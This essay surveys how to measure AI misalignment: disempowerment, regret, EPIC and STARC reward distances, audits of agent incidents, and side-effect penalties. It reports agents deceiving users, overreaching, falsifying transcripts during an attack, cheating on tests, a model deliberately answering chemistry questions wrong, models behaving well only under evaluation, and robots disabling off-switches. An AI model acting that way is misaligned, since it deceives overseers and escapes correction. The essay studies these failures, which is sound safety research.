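Owning the AI companies might not be enough to keep people in control if they no longer worked. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. Suppose a family's wealth grows by 5% a year while the economy grows by 30%. After ten years the family is 63% richer, but its share of the economy has fallen by 88%. Investing in the fastest-growing companies would help, if the family could buy into them. Even then, power would stay with those who had wealth to invest, and many people have none.

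Votes are a better protection because they don't depend on work or wealth. Retired people earn no wages, yet politicians compete for their support, and Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil, so a government doesn't necessarily stop serving people when it stops needing their labour. But retired people live alongside workers, officials and soldiers whom the government does need, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil. Neither example shows what would happen if a government needed almost nobody. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that the pressures they describe are real, but they haven't shown that voters couldn't resist them.

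### Which losses people could reverse

Most of these losses are reversible at first and become permanent only if people also lose the means of reversing them.

| Loss | People can reverse it while | It may become permanent when |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and income | Governments can tax AI companies and share the money | The companies are too powerful to tax |
| Skills | Some people can still teach them | Nobody can do the work without AI |
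| Influence over culture | People can find and spread other ideas | AI systems shape what nearly everyone sees and wants |
| Influence over the state | Elections change policy, and officials can refuse orders | AI systems run the state and nobody can redirect them |
| Control of the future after an AI takeover | The AI is willing to give it back | The AI is unwilling |

Some of these outcomes would take a long time to reverse even under good conditions. For example, switching off X's ranking didn't undo its effect on whom users followed. A country could restore lost incomes much faster than it could train a new generation of engineers or judges.

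A small permanent loss can eventually exceed a severe temporary one. Suppose quality of life in a country scores 100 points a year. A financial crisis lowers the score to 70 for ten years, after which the country fully recovers, having lost 300 points in total. In another country, people permanently lose their influence over the AI systems that run it. These systems run the country slightly less well than before, and the score falls to 95. The loss reaches 300 points after sixty years and continues to grow.

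The second country would also be unable to correct later mistakes. If the AI systems began to harm people in some unexpected way, the rating might fall from 95 to 50 and stay there, whereas the country in crisis could vote for a different policy. Reversibility therefore usually matters more than how bad things are at any one moment. Size still matters when two losses are both permanent. Living comfortably under an AI that has taken over, for example, would be far better than the mass suffering of a near miss.

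Under relative disempowerment, people's loss of power could become permanent while their incomes were rising and public services were better than ever. Kulveit and colleagues list the location of the tipping points beyond which power can't be regained as an open research question.

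## Measuring how far an objective departs from human interests

Counting pairs of outcomes gave the film bonus and the satisfaction predictor the same score, although one led to the video viewer's best outcome and the other to her worst. Researchers have proposed better measures, but each requires information that is often hard to get.

| Measure | Example of a result | What someone has to know |
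|---|---|---|
| Regret | The objective costs the viewer 100 points | Her true interests, and everything the system could do |
| Distance between reward functions | 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Her true interests, as a formula a computer can evaluate |
| Conflict within a population | A 56% chance that two members have incompatible goals | Who belongs to the population, and what each member wants |
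| Conduct | 44 incidents | What the system did, and what its users intended |
| Loss against a baseline | An hour less sleep a night | What happened, and what would have happened otherwise |

### Regret

Regret is the gap between the best result a system could have brought about and the result its objective leads to, both judged by the true objective. Let *J*(π) be the true value that a policy π achieves on average, and let π̂ be the policy that the system's own objective ranks highest. Then

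regret = max *J*(π) − *J*(π̂)

where the maximum covers every policy open to the system.

Suppose the viewer's four outcomes are worth 100 points (a film most evenings), 80 (no viewing), 50 (clips until midnight) and 0 (clips until morning). The film bonus leads to the first outcome, so its regret is 0. The satisfaction predictor leads to the last, so its regret is 100. If the catalogue runs out of good films, the best remaining outcome is worth 80 and the film bonus leads to clips until morning, so its regret rises to 80 even though the objective is the same. An objective's regret is therefore definite only in a particular environment.

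Regret also differs from harm. The recommendation service whose designers rewarded two of four attributes ended with a utility of 14.1 when 20 was possible. Its regret is 5.9 whether people started at 16 and ended up worse off or started at 8 and ended up better off.

The direct way to find an objective's regret is to let a system optimise it and look at the result. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, object that this takes a lot of computation and that a bad result may come from the training instead of the objective. A good result can also mislead, since the film bonus would look perfect in any test with a full catalogue. With a powerful system, the test could also cause the harm it was meant to measure.

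An easier check is to compare a learned reward with people's judgements on a sample of plans, but optimisation leads a system away from the plans in the sample. In an earlier example, an objective with an average error of 0.1 points over 1,000 plans led to a loss of 90 points. An average error below 0.001 would have prevented this, because no score could then have been wrong by 1 point or more, and the loss could not have exceeded 2 points. With a million plans, the same guarantee would require an average error below a millionth of a point.

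In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that a low enough error on the training distribution guarantees low regret. But they also prove that for any fixed level of error, there are data distributions where a reward model can meet that level and still produce a policy with high regret.

### Distances between reward functions

A reward function gives a number to each step a system takes, based on the starting state, the action and the resulting state. Subtracting one function's numbers from another's is a poor way to compare them, because multiplying every reward by 100 changes the numbers without changing which policy is best. Conversely, multiplying every reward by a millionth produces a function that is numerically very close to its negative, even though the two rank policies in reverse order.

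Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which ignores differences that never affect which policy is best. It ignores the scale of the rewards, any constant added to all of them, and potential shaping, which adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′. Φ gives each state a score, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Designers use shaping to give a system hints, such as points for getting nearer to a goal. Over an endless run, these extra points add up to an amount that depends only on the starting state, so they favour no policy over another.

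After removing the shaping, EPIC computes the correlation ρ between the two sets of rewards over a chosen range of steps, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

A small EPIC distance limits regret. If *R* is the true reward and *D* its distance from the system's reward, then the regret of a system that optimises perfectly is at most

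16 *K* ‖*R*‖ *D* / (1 − γ)

‖*R*‖ is the overall size of the true rewards. *K* is large if the best policies often take steps that the coverage distribution rarely includes.

The limit can be very loose. With 32 states, four actions and even coverage of every possible step, *K* can be as high as 4,096. If γ is 0.95 and every reward is +1 or −1, two policies cannot differ by more than 40 points. When *K* is 4,096, the formula gives a limit below 40 only if the distance is below about 0.00003. A distance of 0.1 might go with low regret in practice, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

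EPIC doesn't guarantee a minimum regret either. Gleave and colleagues describe an environment that moves to a random state whatever the system does. Every policy then earns the same expected reward, so regret is zero even if the two reward functions are opposites. They conclude that no distance measure can guarantee a minimum regret for every environment.

Choosing which steps to compare is also difficult. EPIC includes steps that may be impossible in the training environment, which Gleave and colleagues want because those steps may become possible once the system is in use. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward is often inaccurate on steps unlike those in its training data, so the distance may be based on meaningless numbers. Both points seem right. People most need to know how an objective ranks unfamiliar situations, but its scores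 are least reliable there.

### STARC

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances between reward functions for one environment at a time, rather than for all environments. Like EPIC, STARC distances don't depend on scale or shaping. They also don't depend on how a reward is spread over an action's possible results, provided the average stays the same. For example, if an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, rewards of 10 and 0 for those states are equivalent to 5 and 5. The distance between two reward functions is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order.

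Let *R*₁ be the true reward and *R*₂ the system's reward, with *J*₁ the true value of a policy and *d* a STARC distance. Suppose optimisation moves the system from policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that *R*₂ ranks at least as high. Then

*J*₁(π₁) − *J*₁(π₂) ≤ *U* × (max *J*₁ − min *J*₁) × *d*(*R*₁, *R*₂)

for some constant *U*. The left side is the true value lost in the move. The bracket is the full range of true value, from the worst policy to the best. Skalse and colleagues also prove that some such move loses at least *L* times the range times the distance, for another constant *L*. If *U* were 1 and *L* were 0.2, a distance of 0.3 would put the worst possible loss between 6% and 30% of the range. EPIC provides neither guarantee when people measure loss against this range.

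Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with regret, compared with 0.856 for the STARC distance most similar in construction. Changing the last steps of the STARC calculation raised its correlation to 0.873, but the same kind of change lowered EPIC's to 0.052 in one version.

In a larger environment, a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target, they had to estimate the distance from samples. They compared the true reward with four others:

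| Reward | Estimated distance from the true reward |
|---|---|
| The true reward with shaping added | 0.90 |
| Also rewards reaching a second target | 1.26 |
| Random | 1.38 |
| The opposite of the true reward | 1.71 |

The figures are in the right order, but the first should be zero. Skalse and colleagues think the estimate is too high because random noise can only add to it. Someone choosing between candidate rewards could still use these figures to rank them, but not to check that a reward is within some safe distance of the true one.

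### Equal similarity, unequal loss

STARC distances closely track the angle between two reward functions after removing the parts that don't affect policies. The two worked examples of incomplete objectives, the recommendation service and the world with an exponential constraint, show why a small angle does not guarantee a small loss.

Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The service's true utility gives its four attributes weights of (1, 1, 1, 1), while its reward gives them (1, 1, 0, 0), so the cosine is 2 / (√4 × √2), or 0.71. In the other world, the utility weights are (1, 1) and the reward weights are (1, 0), and the cosine is again 0.71. If the attributes vary independently and by equal amounts, the formula EPIC uses gives a distance of 0.38 for both pairs.

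The service ends with 14.1 of a possible 20 points, or 71%, which matches the cosine of 0.71. When the sum of the squared attributes is capped, the optimiser goes as far as it can in the direction of its own weights, so the share of value it keeps equals the cosine. A service that rewards half the attributes twice as much as the others has a cosine of 0.95 and keeps 95% of the value. But in the world with the exponential constraint, utility falls without limit even though the cosine is also 0.71.

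This doesn't contradict the STARC theorem, which assumes finitely many states and actions, so that true value has a lowest level, and which measures loss as a share of the range. Suppose neither attribute in the exponential world can fall below some floor:

| Floor | Best utility | Worst possible utility | Final utility | Regret as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −2 | −0.5 | 26% |
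| −10 | 0 | −20 | −9.3 | 47% |
| −100 | 0 | −200 | −99.3 | 50% |

The loss as a share of the range never goes above a half, while the loss itself grows about as fast as the floor drops. Dividing by the range is sensible for comparing training methods, since the units of reward are arbitrary, but it is less suitable for judging harm. A loss of half the range might mean a few wasted evenings if the system can do little, or a catastrophe if it can do a great deal.

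Computing any of these distances also requires the true reward. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that it is rarely available outside benchmarks, and suggest comparing reward models that different teams trained with different methods or data. If many of the models are close together, they are more likely to be right. This comparison would help find mistakes peculiar to one model, but not a mistake they all share, such as a preference for confident answers that the people rating the answers also had.

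### Conflict within a population

Kierans and colleagues avoid the need for one true reward by asking how often two randomly chosen agents have incompatible goals. With more than two goals, the calculation adds up every pair of groups. Suppose 100 agents care about what the video service does:

- 60 viewers want less late-night viewing.
- 25 agents want more viewing: 24 people at the company, and the ranking system.
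- 15 filmmakers want the service to promote long films.

If all three goals are incompatible with one another, the conflicting pairs number 60 × 25 = 1,500, 60 × 15 = 900 and 25 × 15 = 375. That makes 2,775 of the 4,950 possible pairs, a score of 0.56. In a large population with *k* equally popular goals, the score approaches (*k* − 1)/*k*, so three groups of equal size would score about 0.67.

Goals can also partly conflict. Suppose the viewers' goal has a 20% chance of conflicting with the filmmakers' goal, since a film can end before midnight, and the company's goal has a 40% chance. The three products become 1,500, 180 and 150, and the score falls to 0.37. Whoever uses the model decides how to get those percentages. Agents with no goal count as conflicting with nobody, so including them lowers the score.

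The score describes the whole population, and in its basic form it gives every agent the same chance of selection. The ranking system, which decides what everyone sees, therefore counts for as much as one filmmaker, and removing it changes the score from 0.561 to 0.557. Comparing the system's goal with each person's would better show how far it departs from what people want. It is incompatible with the goals of 75 of the 99 people, or 76%. Kierans and colleagues discuss dropping the assumption of equal selection, but even then the score would measure what people want, which may not be what is good for them.

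### Scoring what systems do

Auditors can record and grade a system's behaviour without determining what it is really pursuing. Shen and colleagues did this with paired scores for business success and ethical adherence. This approach requires records and a standard of conduct, but not a formula for human interests.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the broadest audit of this kind. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored those models. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't have made it very hard to shut down. It expected this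 to change substantially within months.

METR collected 44 incidents in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, as part of its evidence on motive. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes the two scales it used to grade them. The overreach scale measures how far an agent knowingly went beyond its assignment, for example by breaking out of a restricted environment. The deception scale covers the steps the agent took to avoid detection or hide evidence, such as lying to the user.

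Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier is for agents that stayed within the bounds of the task, and the highest is for those that resisted active investigation or shutdown. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* reports that 25 of the 44 incidents involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents in these incidents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from the logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught them all. Evidence from later in the year is less reassuring, since agents in the July attack on Hugging Face falsified parts of their transcripts.

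The count of 44 incidents doesn't measure how often such incidents occur. METR's own tests supplied 18 of them, public documents 24, and companies that asked for anonymity 2. METR had found more than 100 cases of cheating in its tests and kept only the most interesting. Of the public incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models and 3 from OpenAI. This may show only that Anthropic published more detail, and ranking companies by such counts would reward those that disclose less. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

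*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that 16% of successful runs on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating. Because this figure is a rate, it is more useful for comparing models than a count of incidents, but it comes from difficult tests and is weak evidence of how models behave in everyday use.

The grading has weaknesses too. Claude Opus 4.7 placed incidents within their tiers, and seven of the incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7. METR also admits that it depends on good relations with the companies, which could leave the project without any announcement. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. These are reasons to treat the report as a minimum account of what went wrong. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls for common templates for classifying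 and reporting misaligned behaviour, which would make counts from different companies easier to compare.

Developers can also search ordinary conversations for misalignment. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had AI judges look for conversations in which a user's mood got worse, then work out whether ChatGPT had caused it. The judges rated each problem from 0 (no misalignment) to 7 (most severe), and more capable judges agreed more closely with human experts. Conversations in which the user's mood got worse were about twice as likely to violate OpenAI's published rules for its models.

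Sheahan doesn't give the underlying rate, and doubling a low rate may not help much. If 1% of other conversations broke the rules, 2% of the conversations with a worsening mood would, and the judges would still have to read about 50 of those to find one violation. The method would also miss the video viewer on most nights, because she enjoys the clips while watching them.

### From conduct to loss

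One of Sheahan's examples shows how much the severity of a violation can differ from the harm it causes. A user asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro to delete some data, but the request could have meant either certain cells or whole rows. ChatGPT assumed whole rows and didn't suggest a backup, and the user lost all the data. Under OpenAI's rules this was a minor violation. It would score very low on METR's scales, because ChatGPT didn't deceive the user or knowingly go beyond the request. Yet it may have done more harm than most of METR's 44 incidents, many of which took place in tests.

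A detailed record of what AI agents did may not show how much harm they caused. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the agents carried out about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face over two and a half days and compromised credentials on four other platforms. These figures describe the scale of the attack. Measuring the harm would require adding up repairs, lost work and any misuse of what the agents took.

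Measuring a loss requires something to compare it with. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the hospital's selections with a simulated fairer selection, and the experiments on X randomly assigned people to different feeds. Random assignment is the best way to find out what would otherwise have happened to a person. It is less good at showing what would happen if everyone's feed changed at once, because people would then also change what they post.

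Permanent losses, such as humans losing control of the world, matter most and are the hardest to measure. No experiment can supply a baseline for them because there is only one world, so estimates depend on models and judgement, as Greenblatt's figures for deaths in an AI takeover do.

### What nobody can certify

Past measurements of a system don't guarantee how it will behave next. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that no general method can provide such a guarantee while being sound, complete and tractable. A sound method never passes a misaligned system, and a complete one never rejects an aligned system. A tractable method finishes in a time that grows no faster than some power of the system's size.

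Agarwal illustrates this with a simple system that receives a number between 0 and 1 and should always answer "1". It answers "1" only when the number is above its threshold θ. It counts as aligned if it answers correctly on at least 95% of the range, so θ must be at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 passes and one with θ = 0.06 fails, but their answers differ only for numbers between 0.04 and 0.06. A tester who never tries a number in that gap can't tell the two systems apart and, to be sound, must reject both, including the aligned one.

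The example is easier than it looks, because a tester who knows that the limit is 0.05 can try that number and immediately tell the two systems apart. Agarwal's proof avoids this by waiting until the tester has chosen what to try, then placing the limit in a gap between those choices. With *n* tests, the tester wrongly rejects a range of aligned systems at least 1/(2(*n* + 1)) wide, which for nine tests is at least 5% of all thresholds. This is a reasonable model of real testing, where nobody knows in advance which inputs will cause trouble. But it covers only testers who try inputs and observe the answers. Someone who could look inside the system and read off θ wouldn't need to test it, so the result is also an argument for learning how models work internally.

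Agarwal's other theorem does apply to testers who can look inside. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no method can always check quickly whether a property holds for every input to an ordinary neural network, and for systems that can carry out any computation, no method is always right. Today's language models have fixed limits on memory and precision, so only the limit on speed applies to them. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, and finds that checking a fixed, finite system is possible in principle but can take impractically long. These results concern the worst case, and a particular system may be much easier to check.

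People can have any two of the requirements by giving up the third.

| What people give up | What they can still do | The catch |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Prove that a small network obeys a rule on every input in a limited range | The time needed can grow exponentially |
| Accepting every aligned system | Quickly prove that a network obeys a rule within a smaller region | No guarantee outside the region |
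| Never passing a misaligned system | Test a sample and estimate how often the system fails | A misaligned system may pass |

Agarwal tested how much a quick proof method could verify by training a tiny network, with 32 hidden units, to give an output of at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. The method certified up to 49% of the region but was inconclusive from 64% upwards. The network was only 95% accurate, so its output may have fallen below 0.5 in some of the remainder. A language model is billions of times larger, and a rule such as "don't harm the user" is far harder to write down than a minimum output.

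All the usual ways of evaluating language models belong in the last row of the table. Agarwal proposes that developers state what each safety claim covers and what it doesn't. That seems a modest and useful demand, since a failure rate with a stated scope is worth having even when a certificate is impossible.

### Models that recognise a test

Estimating a failure rate from a sample also assumes that the system behaves the same during a test as at any other time. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows that a model that behaves well only under evaluation can match a well-aligned one on every test, and that any clue that an evaluation is under way can be enough to make this possible.

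Santos-Grueiro trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama to show that such a model can exist. It complied perfectly when the prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation, and less consistently when the signs were indirect. Ordinary training was enough to produce this behavior. A model that had only learned the typical wording of tests would behave the same way, so this one needn't have been hiding anything. The experiment doesn't show how often commercial models behave this way.

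Some evidence suggests that the problem affects real scores. Großmann cites a 2026 study by Deckenbach and colleagues, who trained models further on texts describing how evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, even though the texts hadn't taught them to refuse. Models can also hide their abilities. CSIS describes a chemistry test in which a model read that its developers wouldn't release it if it did too well, and reasoned that it should get some answers wrong.

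METR gave little weight to benchmarks of how models tend to behave, and left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It relied more on incidents that occurred while agents were working on other tasks. The agents are less likely to have changed their behaviour for the evaluators in these cases, but this evidence is available only after something has gone wrong.

### Whose losses count

Suppose a company can choose between two systems, each of which affects 100 people.

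| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on 95 people | +2 each | +0.5 each |
| Effect on the other 5 | −20 each | +0.5 each |
| Total | +90 | +50 |
| Effect on the worst-off person | −20 | +0.5 |

If the true objective is the total, choosing B has a regret of 40. If the true objective is to protect whoever does worst, B has no regret and A has a regret of 20.5, even though the facts are the same. EPIC and STARC can't determine which objective is the true one, because someone has to choose the true reward before calculating a distance from it. An average doesn't show what happens to the five people, so it would be better to publish results for each affected group alongside the total, as Obermeyer and colleagues did for Black and White patients.

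Audits of conduct involve the same choice. METR defines incidents as acts against users' intentions, so it would not count an agent that harmed a stranger at its user's request. In another of Sheahan's examples, a user wanted to make a girl they liked cry, and ChatGPT helped with increasingly harsh tactics. OpenAI's rules are meant to protect the girl, but she wasn't part of the conversation, and the judges found it only because the user became anxious when she didn't reply.

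## Limiting harm through the design of the system

Designers who know that an objective omits some of what people care about can still try to limit the harm. They can penalise the system for changing the world, keep it close to ordinary behaviour, let people correct its objective as it works, or cap the harm it may do. None of these methods requires a complete list of what people care about, but each requires something else that may be hard to provide.

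Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The objective rewards only quick delivery, so the robot walks into the vase. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but would also need penalties for harming the lamp, the cat and the jigsaw puzzle in the same room. An impact measure, a formula that scores how much an action changes the world, might cover them all.

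### A penalty for changing the world

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose giving an AI the objective

U = u − μR

where u scores success at the task, R scores the AI's impact, and μ sets how much impact counts. They give u a maximum that is fairly easy to approach, so that an enormous success can't pay for an enormous impact.

R compares the world in which people switch the AI on with the world in which it stays off. The two will always differ, if only in the position of a few atoms. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe the world by millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. In one version, R is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. An AI could hardly take over the world without changing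 some of these facts. R might not register one broken vase, because it is meant to detect superintelligent AIs, not clumsy robots.

Setting μ is risky. An obvious method is to start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million small reductions might have no effect and the next might make the AI dangerous. There may be no value of μ at which the AI is both useful and safe.

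A low-impact AI would also avoid very beneficial actions, such as deflecting an asteroid from Earth, because saving everyone is a very large impact. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using two AIs, each of which calculates one of the two coordinates needed to aim a laser at the asteroid. Each AI's objective covers only worlds in which the other AI is off. One coordinate alone would miss the asteroid, so each AI counts its own impact as low, and people can combine the two answers. The method fails if the AIs can observe each other. Naiff and Goel's (2023) review of such proposals, *Low-impact agency*, still describes a formal definition of low impact as elusive.

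### Keeping options open

Later impact measures start from what a change prevents. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalise a robot for making states of the world harder to reach. The reachability of a state is 1 if the robot is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and somewhere in between if getting there takes time. The penalty is

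average over all states x of max(reachability of x from the baseline − reachability of x now, 0)

where the baseline is a state chosen for comparison, such as the room as it would be if the robot had done nothing.

Suppose the room has 20 possible states, because the robot can be in any of ten positions and the vase can be intact or broken. Ignoring travel time, a robot that walks round the vase can still reach all 20, since it could break the vase later. A robot that has broken the vase can reach only ten. Reachability has fallen from 1 to 0 for half the states, so the penalty is 0.5.

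An older method penalizes a robot only if it can no longer return to its starting state. That gives the maximum penalty to any irreversible act, however small. A robot making an omelette would incur it by breaking the first egg, and the penalty would then give it no reason to avoid greater damage, such as burning down the kitchen. Relative reachability distinguishes small losses from large ones, but only to a limited extent. If there are many vases and every combination of broken and intact ones counts equally, breaking the first vase removes half of the states, breaking the second removes a further quarter, and breaking the tenth removes about a thousandth. A robot that has already broken nine vases therefore receives almost no penalty for breaking another. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps by learning the weights from people.

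Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the robot a set of auxiliary goals that it doesn't pursue but must remain able to pursue. Its reward for taking action *a* in state *s* becomes

R(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)

R is the ordinary reward for the task, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ is how much reward the robot could get on auxiliary goal *i* if it took the action and then pursued only that goal. The division keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

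The following figures are invented, and treat each route across the room as a single action.

| Auxiliary goal | If it does nothing | If it breaks the vase | If it walks round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put flowers in the vase | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Reach the window | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Tidy the books | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total change | | 11 | 1 |
| Penalty if λ is 0.67 | | 0.31 | 0.03 |

If the short route earns a reward of 1 but breaks the vase, and the slower route round it earns 0.9, the robot's scores after the penalty are 0.69 and 0.87. The robot therefore takes the slower route, although nobody told it that the vase mattered.

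The designer doesn't have to choose the auxiliary goals well. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and in one test five were enough to prevent the side effect. They argue that damage usually interferes with many goals at once, so protecting the robot's ability to pursue arbitrary goals tends to protect its ability to pursue the right one. If the designer later corrects the objective, the robot can still pursue the corrected version.

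*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) derives a similar penalty from the idea that people may want the robot to do something else afterwards. While it carries the box, the robot earns a small extra reward for every task it could still do later. A task that would take N steps adds an amount proportional to γᴺ, where γ is slightly below 1, and an impossible task adds nothing. If the robot breaks the vase, it therefore loses the extra reward for every future task that involves putting flowers in it.

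These three measures score what the robot could do, which may differ from what people could do. A robot that locked its owner out of the kitchen but kept the key would lose few of its own options. The video service could preserve all of its options while a viewer lost sleep and some of her own options. The measures protect people best when a loss to them is also a loss to the robot, as when a vase breaks.

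### What to compare with

Each measure needs a baseline, and each of the common baselines can produce bad behaviour.

| The robot's effects count as changes from | Possible bad behaviour |
|---|---|
| The room when the robot started | It stops other people from changing anything |
| The room as it would be if the robot had never acted | It undoes its own good work |
| The room as it would be if the robot had skipped its latest action | It fails to prevent damage that it has already set in motion |

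Suppose a robot is working in a room where someone is about to eat an apple. Eating it is irreversible, so a robot penalized for differences from the room's starting state has a reason to take the apple away. Simply rewarding the robot for being able to do future tasks has the same effect, because those tasks can't use an apple that has been eaten. Krakovna and colleagues correct this by imagining a second robot that did nothing during the current task. A future task counts only if the second robot could do it too, which makes the real robot indifferent to what happens to the apple.

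Penalizing a robot for differences from a world in which it never acted causes trouble when its task is to prevent something. Suppose a robot is rewarded for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. Without the robot, the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counts as a change and the robot keeps being penalized for it. The robot can avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward.

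A robot that is penalized only for the effects of its latest action receives one penalty for the rescue and has no reason to reverse it. However, it may also fail to correct harmful effects of its actions. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a robot has to open the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The robot is penalized for opening the door because it can predict that the vase will break. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the robot gains nothing by closing the door.

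People want the robot to close the door it opened but not to put the vase it saved back on the belt, because saving the vase was the task, whereas opening the door was only a means to one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest comparing the outcome with a world in which the robot never acted, and rewarding the robot for as long as the vase is safe instead of for lifting it. This seems like a good partial solution, since it asks designers to specify what they want done, which is easier than specifying everything they don't want done.

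Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If a robot driver on a winding road did nothing, the car would crash, so spilling coffee over the seats counts as harmless if the baseline is doing nothing. Following the road would be a better baseline for a driver, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is hard to define one that suits every task.

### Test results

Turner and colleagues compared several versions of these penalties in small grid worlds, where a robot moves one square at a time. A version passed a test if it produced the best available behaviour.

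| Penalty and baseline | Avoids wedging a crate in a corner | Avoids bumping into a person | Leaves the off-switch alone | Doesn't put a rescued vase back | Lets a pallet reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, never acting | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, never acting | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
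| AUP, skipping the latest action | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The same, counting only losses of ability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The last two rows show why AUP penalises gains as well as losses. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, disabling the off-switch increases the robot's ability to pursue every auxiliary goal. AUP penalises this increase heavily, whereas a penalty on losses alone would not apply to it. The successful version also relied on a perfect model of the grid world to look several steps ahead. A version without such a model disabled the switch, because the robot could have disabled it a moment later anyway, so doing it now seemed to change very little.

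AUP did better than relative reachability because of its baseline, which mattered for the rescued vase, and its penalty on gains as well as losses, which mattered for the off-switch. When Krakovna and colleagues had both measures compare the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had skipped its latest action, both did well in all three of their main tests. On a scale from 0 for the worst behaviour to 1 for the best, both measures scored close to 1 in a test where the robot could push a box into a corner and never get it out. The penalty for being unable to return to the start scored 0, the same as no penalty.

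The tests of future tasks counted bad behaviours in each run. The first column shows the number of times the robot took sushi away from a diner, and the other columns show the number of side effects.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes and two coins | Three boxes and three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
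| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
| The same, approximated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method was perfect until it ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. The approximation could handle that puzzle but still caused about a third as many side effects as a robot with no extra reward.

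*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP on a larger scale in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. The player builds or removes patterns of cells, and can accidentally destroy green patterns that its reward doesn't account for. This time a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration, was enough to reduce side effects.

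| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns while new cells keep appearing | 39% | 111% |

Caution didn't always reduce performance, though it left a good deal of damage in some tasks. A simpler penalty for every cell that differed from the start led to less damage on some tasks where little else changed, but the player earned less reward. When new cells kept appearing, a player with this penalty wandered and usually earned nothing.

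The weight of the penalty, λ, mattered here too. In separate runs, Turner and colleagues found that raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the player more cautious, and that the player stopped moving altogether when they raised λ further. In the earlier grid worlds, a robot with λ above 1 never reached the goal, because doing so ended the run and with it the robot's ability to pursue anything else.

These are good results for methods that use no information about what people value. But in the games, only a few moving obstacles and a hungry diner stood in for people with interests of their own, and the researchers could count the damage exactly.

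### Small changes that add up

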